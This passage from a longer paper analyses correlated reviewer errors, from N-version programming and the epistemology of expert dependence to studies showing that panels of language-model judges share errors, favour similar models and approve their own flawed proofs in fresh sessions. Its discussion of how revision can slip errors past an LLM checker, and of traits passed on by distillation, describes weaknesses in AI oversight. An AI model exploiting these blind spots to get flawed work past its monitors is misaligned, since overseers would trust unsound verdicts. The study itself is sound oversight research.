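The criticism about size has some force, because a program of a few hundred lines is a narrow test. Knight and Leveson themselves said that their result might not extend to other applications. But a NASA study of twenty programs from four universities, whose team included John Kelly, one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults from the original experiment and concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would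 do little to reduce correlated failures.

Majority voting can still help when failures aren't independent. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, single programs failed on average about 700 times in a million inputs, and groups of three that voted by majority failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of roughly forty.

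It is also hard to show that reviewers' errors are independent in cases that matter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can confirm independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires, and that independence isn't plausible enough to assume without proof. The same difficulty arises with a panel that rarely errs, because there are few joint errors to count.

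In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 language models as the programmers. Each model wrote the program from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

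The programming language had almost no effect on which inputs caused joint failures, where two or more programs failed on the same input. The Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs. There were only 429 in total, so at least 416 inputs must have caused joint failures in all three languages.

Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought their specification did not cause the faults they found, and they may have been right. But an unclear passage is a shared cause of error that isolation cannot remove, because everyone has to read it. Voting helped here too, though less than in 1986. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

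### Arguments that mislead most careful readers

In the example with easy and hard flaws, a reviewer had at least an even chance of catching a hard one, but some flawed arguments fool most careful readers. Suppose each careful reader accepts a certain flawed proof with probability 0.9, and the readers are isolated and err independently. A majority of nine then accepts the proof with probability above 0.999. Independence makes the panel worse here because it nearly eliminates the chance that a single sceptical reading decides the outcome.

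A stricter rule helps somewhat. All nine reviewers accept this flawed proof only 39% of the time, so a panel that rejects whenever anyone objects would usually turn it down. But if the same reviewers wrongly reject 10% of sound proofs, each has the same 90% chance of accepting a sound proof as of accepting this one. The votes on the two proofs then follow the same pattern, so no rule for counting votes can tell them apart, and someone would have to look at the reasons behind the objections.

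Unanimous agreement can be a warning sign. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) models nine AI agents who vote on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten they all rely on misleading evidence and each is wrong 90% of the time. The majority verdict is wrong in about 12% of all cases but in 24% of unanimous ones, because misled agents all agree more often than agents judging ordinary cases. Unanimity is a warning sign only when evidence misleads agents more reliably than it normally guides them. If the misleading evidence made each agent wrong only 80% of the time, 10% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong, slightly below the rate for all majority verdicts.

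Authors throw away arguments whose faults they notice, and colleagues catch others. The flawed arguments that still reach a panel therefore tend to have flaws that the usual checks don't reveal, and reviewers can't ignore such arguments as very rare. Kempe's argument had a flaw of this kind, which never shows on a small map.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. One explanation they suggested was that compilers and ordinary testing catch idiosyncratic slips but leave behind the mistakes that people typically make. The UCLA figures fit this explanation, though the numbers are small. Programmers there found one pair of identical faults among 82 faults before acceptance and another pair among 11 afterwards.

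The same thing happens inside a panel. In the example where half of all flaws are hard, hard flaws make up 83% of the flaws that one reviewer misses and 96% of those that two reviewers both miss. A third isolated reviewer therefore misses 48% of the flaws that remain, although the same reviewer would miss only 30% of a random sample of flaws.

Revision makes the selection much stronger. Suppose an author is trying to prove something false and writes a new version after each rejection. If each version has a 30% chance of fooling the reviewer, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 97%. This can happen even with an honest author, who may sincerely believe that each new version answers the last objection.

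Real revision is probably worse than these repeated draws, because the reviewer's objections show the author what the reviewer checks. If the reviewer checks every division but never checks whether a limit exists, revisions will fix the bad divisions but leave any bad limits in place. An automated system that rewrites a proof until a language model approves it can leave in the errors that the model misses, even if nobody intends this, and a fresh session of the same model may well miss them too.

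Revision also improves sound arguments. When the theorem is true, a reviewer's objections often lead the author to repair a real gap, so several drafts alone are no reason to distrust a proof. But the reviewer who asked for the changes can't easily tell whether a flaw has been repaired or just hidden better.

An editor can guard against this by keeping a second reviewer out of the revisions and asking for a verdict only on the final version. How much this helps depends on whether both reviewers find the same flaws difficult. In the example above, if the flaws that got past the first reviewer are just as hard for the second, the second reviewer misses 43% of them. If they are no harder for the second reviewer than any other flaws, the miss rate returns to 30%.

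## How much a further endorsement is worth

According to Premise 5, agreement among reviewers is strong evidence because independent errors rarely coincide. To test this, we need to measure how much evidence one more approval adds, including when errors are not independent.

The usual measure of a further endorsement's worth is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a reviewer approves if the argument is sound, divided by the probability that they approve if it is flawed. Both probabilities are conditional on the verdicts we already have. A ratio of 1 means that the approval is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means that it is evidence against the argument.

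Suppose each reviewer accepts 95% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones. By Bayes' rule, the first approval multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. Even odds become 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. If the reviewers' errors are independent, each further approval multiplies the odds by 3.2 again, so three approvals bring them to about 32 to 1, or 97%.

Later approvals are worth less when some flaws are harder to see than others. In the earlier example with easy and hard flaws, the second reviewer misses 43% of the flaws that got past the first, so the second approval has a ratio of 2.2. The third has a ratio of 2.0.

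### When a follower adds nothing

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers. Likewise, a rumour is no more credible the fourth time we hear it if everyone is repeating the same source.

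Goldman proves the point by splitting the likelihood ratio for two endorsements into two factors. Write A₁ and A₂ for the first and second reviewers' approvals:

P(A₁ and A₂ | sound) / P(A₁ and A₂ | flawed) = [P(A₁ | sound) / P(A₁ | flawed)] × [P(A₂ | A₁ and sound) / P(A₂ | A₁ and flawed)]

The first factor is the value of the first approval, and the second is what the other reviewer adds. A blind follower approves whenever the first reviewer does, so the second factor is 1/1 and the follower's approval adds nothing. Someone who goes along with the first reviewer only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if that rate is the same for sound and flawed arguments. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

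The third reviewer's endorsement in a cascade adds no evidence, because they approve regardless of their own reading. The second reviewer's adds a little. If each reading is right 70% of the time, a second reviewer who sees that the first has approved will also approve 85% of sound arguments and 65% of flawed ones. The second approval is therefore about 1.3 times as likely for a sound argument as for a flawed one, compared with 2.3 times for the first.

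Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add support to the first. The second expert may reach the same conclusion by a separate route, such as another experiment. Or they may listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and find that the objections fail. Isolated reviewers can add support only in the first way.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may assume experts' opinions are statistically independent unless we have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because the same person or group so often influences people in the same field. The experiments with separately written programs give good reason to side with Goldman.

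### Followers who choose well

David Coady, another philosopher, objected in 2006 that followers can provide evidence by choosing well whom to follow. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language overview of the debate, explains this with a weather forecast. People who repeat a forecaster's prediction may know little about the weather but a good deal about which forecasters have been right before.

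Suppose an editor can't tell whether the first reviewer is careful or careless, and thinks the two equally likely. Both kinds approve 95% of sound arguments, but a careful reviewer also approves 10% of flawed ones, and a careless reviewer approves 90%. The first reviewer is then 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, times as likely to approve a sound argument as a flawed one.

A second person, who knows the reviewers but never reads the argument, backs a careful reviewer's approval 80% of the time and a careless one's 20% of the time. Most approvals of flawed arguments come from careless reviewers, so this person backs 50% of the approvals given to sound arguments but only 26% of those given to flawed ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.9, so this endorsement is worth as much as the first.

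Coady is right, then, that a follower can add evidence, but Goldman's formula already allows for this, and under it such followers can add little in total. At most, they convince the editor that the first reviewer is careful, and a careful reviewer's approval has a ratio of only 9.5. If the editor already knows the reviewer is careful, the followers add nothing. Few mathematicians in the 1880s can have doubted Cayley's ability, so anyone who accepted Kempe's proof on Cayley's word gave others almost no further reason to believe it.

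Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the independence requirement altogether. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett sets out the argument using three students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite, and Chad copies Beth. Most people would say that Chad's answer shouldn't count.

Lackey replies that the worth of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied Beth's answer. If he checked it, or at least considered whether she was trustworthy, his agreement is worth something. If he copied blindly, he wasn't thinking rationally and isn't Beth's equal as a judge of the question, which is reason enough to ignore him. Lackey argues that neither case requires a rule that dependent opinions don't count.

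The point about checking is correct. Suppose a second reviewer starts from the first reviewer's approval, finds half of the remaining flaws and never objects to a sound argument. The second approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, even though the reviewer would have approved by default.

### Agreement that anyone could have predicted

Barnett replies to Lackey with a case in which everyone is rational, yet the number of people on each side doesn't matter. One method tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, and another tells it from its strut. Each is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn uses the first method and says a certain chicken is female, while millions of people use the second and say it is male.

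The millions' agreement is no stronger evidence than one of their opinions, even if they have never met and each discovered the method alone, because anyone who knows one result knows all the others. Without Dawn, we should be 90% confident that the chicken is male whether we hear from one of them or all of them. They are as isolated as reviewers could be, yet their errors always coincide. The same would be true of copies of a program that gives the same verdict every time it reads a proof.

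Barnett draws a general test from this. One opinion depends completely on another if, before hearing either, we could be certain of the first given the second. The test explains why Chad's trust in Beth can matter. When he copies her opinion, we learn that he found her trustworthy, but we learn nothing if we already knew he would.

A second opinion can add nothing even when we can't predict it with certainty, as another of Barnett's cases shows. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is right more often than wrong if Beth is reliable enough, but once we know her answer, his adds nothing. Barnett explains this as a mixture of dependence and noise. Goldman's formula gives the result directly, because Chad agrees with Beth five times out of six whether she is right or wrong.

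One person's opinions can also vary in how much they depend on someone else's. In one version of the exam, Chad copies Beth's answer when she is most confident and otherwise works the problem out himself. His agreement is then no further evidence for her most confident answers, but it is some evidence for the others. An editor who receives two enthusiastic approvals might ask whether the second reviewer deferred to the first one's enthusiasm.

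Dependence can even make agreement more valuable. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six. If their errors are independent, they are right with probability 25/26, or about 96%, when they agree. If they never make the same mistake, they are certain to be right when they agree. Barnett thinks milder cases are realistic, for example when two people are weak in different areas.

The table gives the value of a second approval in the cases so far. The last row uses the earlier pair of reviewers who find different flaws hard to spot.

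| Second reviewer | Approves after the first if sound | Approves after the first if flawed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Copies unless a die shows six | 83% | 83% | 1 |
| Is second in a cascade, with readings 70% accurate | 85% | 65% | 1.3 |
| Backs reviewers who seem careful | 50% | 26% | 1.9 |
| Approves by default but catches half of the flaws | 100% | 50% | 2 |
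| Reads alone, some flaws harder than others | 95% | 43% | 2.2 |
| Reads alone, independent errors | 95% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Reads alone, strong where the first is weak | 95% | 17% | 5.7 |

Nothing in this dispute refutes Goldman's formula. Coady and Lackey are right that an approval can count even if the reviewer was following someone, but the chicken case shows that Lackey is wrong to reject any independence requirement. To judge how much a further approval is worth, an editor has to estimate how often that reviewer would have agreed with the first if the argument had been flawed.

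### Reporting one's own reading

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that a reviewer can rationally set aside a colleague's approval, even if it is evidence, because what experts believe can differ from what they put forward as experts. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion can report only what the symptoms and test results suggest, though the doctor may privately think the first diagnosis is probably right.

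A reviewer can do the same. Someone who finds a possible flaw in a proof that Cayley has accepted can report the flaw and still bet that Cayley is right. Reporting it benefits those who read the reports, so reviewers who care only about being right themselves may not do it. Dellsén's kind of autonomy excludes only the direct influence of other people's opinions. An expert who assesses a colleague's argument and finds it convincing remains autonomous.

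Dellsén proves that this makes agreement more reliable, other things being equal. The proof compares two groups whose members are individually equally likely to accept a claim. It measures dependence as the probability that all of them accept, divided by what that probability would be if their verdicts were unrelated. By Bayes' rule,

P(sound | all accept) = P(sound) × P(all accept | sound) / P(all accept)

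If both groups are equally likely to agree on a sound argument, the less dependent group is less likely to agree on a flawed one, so its agreement is stronger evidence that the argument is sound.

That last condition is hard to meet, because independent reviewers are also less likely to agree on a sound argument. In the running example, three isolated reviewers all accept 86% of sound arguments, while a group whose members copy the first accepts 95%. Dellsén shows that the result still holds if dependence falls by a larger factor than agreement on sound arguments does. If half of all arguments are sound, isolating the reviewers reduces dependence by a factor of 1.41 and agreement on sound arguments by a factor of 1.11. Approval by all three is then 32 times as likely for a sound argument as for a flawed one, compared with 3.2 times in the copying group.

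Dellsén accepts that other considerations can outweigh this benefit, since autonomous experts may agree more slowly and on fewer things. A more serious limit for reviewing is that the proof concerns statistical dependence, and autonomy does nothing to remove common causes of error.

### The effective number of reviewers

One way to express how much dependence weakens a panel is to ask how many independent reviewers would carry as much information. Score each reviewer 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict, and let *v* be the variance of one score. The average of *n* independent scores has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance for *m* independent reviewers, *v*/*m*, gives

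effective number of reviewers: *m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine reviewers whose errors have an average correlation *r* of 0.25 count as three independent reviewers. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so no panel with this correlation counts as more than four. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that even a correlation of 0.01 sets a limit of 100.

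The formula describes how far an average is likely to stray, so it suits a panel that averages scores. It doesn't give the chance that everyone misses the same flaw. Consider two panels of nine whose members each miss 30% of flaws:

- **Hard and easy flaws:** the flaws are the half-easy, half-hard mixture from the earlier example.
- **Shared blind spot:** everyone misses 7.5% of flaws, and each reviewer separately misses about 24% of the rest.

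In both panels the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.19, so each panel of nine counts as 3.6 independent reviewers. That many independent reviewers would all miss a flaw about 1.4% of the time, but all nine reviewers miss it about 0.1% of the time in the first panel and 7.5% of the time in the second.

A correlation also doesn't show why reviewers err together. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give the example of doctors who may reach the same diagnosis because they had similar training, used the same test results or talked to each other. These causes can produce the same correlation but need different responses. A new test would help if the doctors relied on one faulty result, but not if they had all learned to misread the test in the same way.

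### The limit set by a shared blind spot

Suppose, as before, that reviewers separately accept 95% of sound arguments and miss 30% of ordinary flaws. Now add a 5% chance that a flaw lies in a blind spot that all of them share, so that everyone misses it. All *n* reviewers accept a sound argument with probability 0.95ⁿ. They accept a flawed one with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ, so unanimous approval has a likelihood ratio of

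0.95ⁿ / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ)

The table compares this with fully independent errors. In its last column, reviewers who can't see an argument's real flaw still raise a mistaken objection 5% of the time, as they do with sound arguments.

| Unanimous reviewers | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Blind spot, with mistaken objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 32 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
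| 5 | 318 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 32,000 | 12.6 | 20.0 |

A shared blind spot covering one flaw in twenty reduces the value of nine approvals from 32,000 to about 13. It would be hard to notice by testing reviewers one at a time, because it raises each reviewer's miss rate only from 30% to 33.5%.

As with hard flaws, the share of blind-spot flaws among the flawed arguments that get through rises with each reviewer, from 66% after three reviewers to 96% after five. A sixth reviewer with the same blind spot would therefore catch almost none of the flawed arguments that remain.

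In the middle column, the sixth approval lowers the ratio. Nine reviewers all accept a sound argument only 63% of the time, because at least one of them often raises a mistaken objection, but they always accept an argument with a blind-spot flaw. This assumes that reviewers never raise a mistaken objection to such an argument. The last column removes that assumption, and the ratio keeps rising towards 20.

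If a share *b* of flaws lies in the blind spot, the ratio can't exceed 1/*b* in either version, so this ceiling is more robust than the fall. Adding reviewers of this kind can raise confidence from even odds to 99% only if blind-spot flaws make up no more than about 1% of all flaws.

The ceiling matters most for surprising claims. Suppose only one in a hundred purported proofs of a famous conjecture is sound. Nine approvals with independent errors would raise the probability to 99.7%, but a ratio of 20 would raise it only to 17%. So although Premise 5 is correct as arithmetic, it can be badly misleading when errors are only approximately independent.

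### Witnesses who agree too often

The fall in confidence can be much steeper with eyewitnesses. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) modelled a police identity parade, in which each witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line made up of the suspect and several other people. The model's error rates came from an experiment with a simulated crime, in which witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% picked someone anyway, so each witness has a 13.3% chance of picking an innocent suspect in a line of six.

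The researchers then supposed that the police sometimes run a biased parade, for example one where the suspect stands out. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. The researchers started from even odds of guilt and calculated how confident a court should be when every witness picks the suspect.

If 1% of parades are biased, confidence peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and then falls, so it never reaches 95%. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

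The fall is steep because honest witnesses are unreliable. Ten of them would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 fair parades, compared with 35% of the time in biased ones. A long run of agreement therefore suggests bias. Reviewers who accept 95% of sound arguments often agree, so their agreement is much less suspicious. An editor has more reason to worry about unanimity when the proof is so difficult that even good reviewers usually raise some mistaken objection.

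Gunn and colleagues connect their result to an old rule of Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges condemned. The Talmud explains that the court had to postpone sentence to the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. In the researchers' model, requiring at least one dissenting judge substantially reduces false convictions when a trial has a small chance of bias. They caution that real judges talk to one another, so the exact figures are probably wrong.

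A similar rule would make little sense for the reviewers in the table. Nine unanimous approvals still favour the argument by 12.6 to 1, and unanimity would count against it only with 59 reviewers or more. An editor therefore has no reason to reject a proof because all the reviewers approve, though there is good reason to stop adding similar reviewers after about five.

In Gunn and colleagues' last example, confidence reaches a ceiling but does not fall. Cryptographic programs often need to check that a large number is prime. Each round of the Rabin–Miller test detects a non-prime at least 75% of the time, so the probability that *k* rounds all miss it is at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 64 rounds, this bound is 2⁻¹²⁸, a common security target.

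But a stray memory error can change a single bit of the program and make it accept non-primes as well. The researchers estimate the chance of this at *p* = 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that stays in ordinary memory for a month. The probability of accepting a non-prime is then

4⁻ᵏ(1 − *p*) + *p*

The risk can never fall below *p*, which is more than a trillion trillion times the target. After about 21 rounds, further rounds make almost no difference, even though each is a fresh test. Memory with strong error correction reduces the risk almost to the target, because it removes the fault that all the rounds share.

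## How far language models share their errors

A panel of language models could have a limit like that of the Rabin–Miller test, because models in separate sessions may still share errors caused by the argument they read or by how they were built.

### How models come to share errors

Developers first train a base model to predict a large amount of text, then tune it with examples and feedback until it answers questions well. Two models can share errors because their training texts overlap, one was trained on the other's outputs, their developers tuned them in similar ways, or both are versions of the same base model.

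The best evidence of what causes shared errors comes from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted a fault in a teacher model by training it on lists, some of which broke off after the seventh item. One teacher made this error in 2.25% of samples. A student that learned from it under one training objective made the error in 99 of 6,400 samples, or about 1.5%, while students trained under another objective made it in none of 6,400. The first objective penalises a student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write, including its rare mistakes, while the second mainly penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't.

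*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found the same effect in programs that classify sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 pairings, a student model distilled from a teacher repeated more of that teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without one. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added, so it can make a reviewer more accurate but less independent.

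Distillation can even pass on traits that the training text never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes picked up the obsession. The effect may matter little for reviewing, because the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a particular method of tuning, and because a fondness for cats is very different from a mistake in reasoning.

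A common base model is an obvious cause of shared errors when the developer discloses it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared two of Meta's models, one of which adds vision to a related language model. When both were wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between those two models, so an editor who wanted two separate reviewers could easily have chosen them.

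Researchers have only inferred that overlapping text and similar tuning contribute to shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests shared web text, similar tuning and similar architecture as explanations, but doesn't test them separately. The correlations also overstate how much the models have in common, because the same unexpected events cause errors for all forecasters. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

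### When two models are both wrong

Kim and colleagues collected models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42.3% on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm.

These figures are hard to interpret without subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so random picks would agree 12.7% of the time. The models' agreement above chance was about 40% of the maximum possible on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face, so the two results are closer than they first appear.

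Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but more accurate models also agreed more, even when from different companies. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the figure is about 74% for two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy.

Some of this agreement may have little to do with shared reasoning. A wrong option can be nearly right and so attract the better models. Models may also favour certain answer letters when they are unsure. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that such a preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after overall skill, though the pattern depended on a single small model.

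The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an older test of 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But cases this extreme are rare, and every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

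A reviewer who can only accept or reject a flawed proof can be wrong only by accepting it, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for such reviewers is how often both are wrong. The multiple-choice results are still informative, because a question's difficulty can explain why two models both answer incorrectly but doesn't by itself explain why they choose the same wrong answer. Two models that tend to make the same false step will probably both accept that step in someone else's proof.

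### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built the correction for chance into a measure of similarity, which they call CAPA. It has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose we count two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions, so 82% agreement gives a similarity of 0. For models that are each right only 60% of the time, chance agreement is 52%, so 82% agreement gives a similarity of 0.63. CAPA refines this by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model assigns to every option.

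Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to hard questions, without an answer key. They used a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

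A judge may do this without favouritism. If it has no answer key, it has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to pass mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues showed the simplest form of this effect by using one model's answers to grade other models. Models less accurate than the judge got higher marks than they deserved, because some of their wrong answers matched the judge's, while more accurate models got lower marks than they deserved.

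Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and again the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. It was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, which is consistent with similar tuning playing a part but can't prove it. Proving it would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

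It would be a mistake to conclude that better models make worse panels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates accuracy from correlation. If two reviewers miss flaws with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, then

probability that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

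Two strong reviewers can be much safer than two weak ones, even if their errors are more closely correlated. If two weak reviewers each miss 30% of flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, they will both miss the same 13% of flaws. For two strong reviewers who each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, that figure is 2.6%.

### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested premise 4 directly on a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models labelled the same items in separate calls, so none could see another's answer. In the main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For each item, 100 people had already chosen a label, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. On a sample of 1,000 items, the individual models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 72%.

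The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. With independent errors, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item on average. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model. When Kohli simulated nine models with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

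All nine models gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong, so assuming independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 400.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar sets of items and on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two replies to a user.

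| Task | Effective number of nine models | Majority right | Best single model right | Majority right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better reply | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

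The best single model matched or beat the panel throughout, but identifying that model requires knowing the correct answers. Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised the majority's accuracy on the main set by only 0.2 points. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other models also raised it. The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when the instructions were reworded, the order of the labels was reversed or randomness was added to the answers. It fell to 1.94 when Kohli asked the models to reason step by step.

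A common base model can't explain much of the correlation in these results. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The cause must be something common to the whole industry or something in the test items.

### People on the same items

Human annotators did better on this measure. Kohli estimated an effective number for ten people of 5.8 on the main set, 4.8 on the second and 4.0 on the third. This corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.17 between people's errors, so the models' errors were two to five times as correlated. Wei and colleagues found a similar ratio for reviews of conference papers.

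The comparison probably makes people look better than they are. Kohli drew the ten human labels for each item from the same 100 that decided the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as the correct answer and never appears as a shared human error. People's careless slips also raise their effective number, because the slips are independent, but they don't make anyone more accurate.

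### How much the test can show

Many of the main task's items have no clear answer, such as whether "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies that he is giving a concert. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. When nine models all differ from a divided crowd, they may just be interpreting a vague sentence in another reasonable way. But the effective number was still 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The replies in RewardBench also have fixed answers that don't depend on a crowd.

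Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models separately judge claims that are clearly true or false. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average, and that their errors had a correlation of 0.25. For the worst pairs, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

Some of these shared errors can be counted without an answer key. If two models each accept both that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger, both must have made a mistake. This check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. It misses the rest because models that accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

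Difficulty is harder to rule out. Kohli's simulation sorted items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, which explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in the majority's accuracy, or 13.5% with ten levels. But Eckhardt and Lee's model defines difficulty as the share of possible reviewers who would go wrong, and an item that people find easy could mislead most language models. The unexplained part may therefore be difficulty specific to language models. Whether it is affects the choice of remedy, but a panel made up only of language models will do equally badly either way.

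*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on estimating unknown quantities. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, its separate answers were almost uncorrelated, as isolation should ensure. But the average errors were strongly correlated between models, at 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the effect of extreme values. On two of the four question sets, averaging all the models removed none of the bias. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main reason, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error by only about 5%.

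Kohli's nine models, including GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but the trend Kim and Goel found gives no reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be more independent.

### The same model in a fresh session

None of these tasks involves checking a proof, but an informal test from early 2025 did. It used the first question of the 2024 Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for college students. The task is to find every positive whole number *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The only one is *n* = 1. If *n* is at least 3, one can show that *a*, *b* and *c* must all be even, which is impossible once their common factors are divided out. That argument fails for *n* = 2, which needs a separate proof.

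OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrote a proof that wrongly claimed its argument also covered *n* = 2. The same model then gave the proof a perfect score in all four fresh sessions, where nothing showed who had written it. DeepSeek's R1 found the flaw in two of four attempts, so models of the time could detect it. One proof is too few to estimate a miss rate, and this choice of proof made failure likely, because a model's own wrong proof probably contains a mistake that the model tends to make. But the same is true whenever a model reviews its own flawed proof in a fresh session.

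Tests on newer models give similar results, with some exceptions. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, the ordinary checkers repeatedly accepted the same invalid proofs across three trials, so checking again in a new session would probably not have helped. An early version of *QED* (2026), a system that attempts open problems, used the same model, in separate calls, to write and check proofs. The checker often missed subtle flaws, and the developers changed the design.

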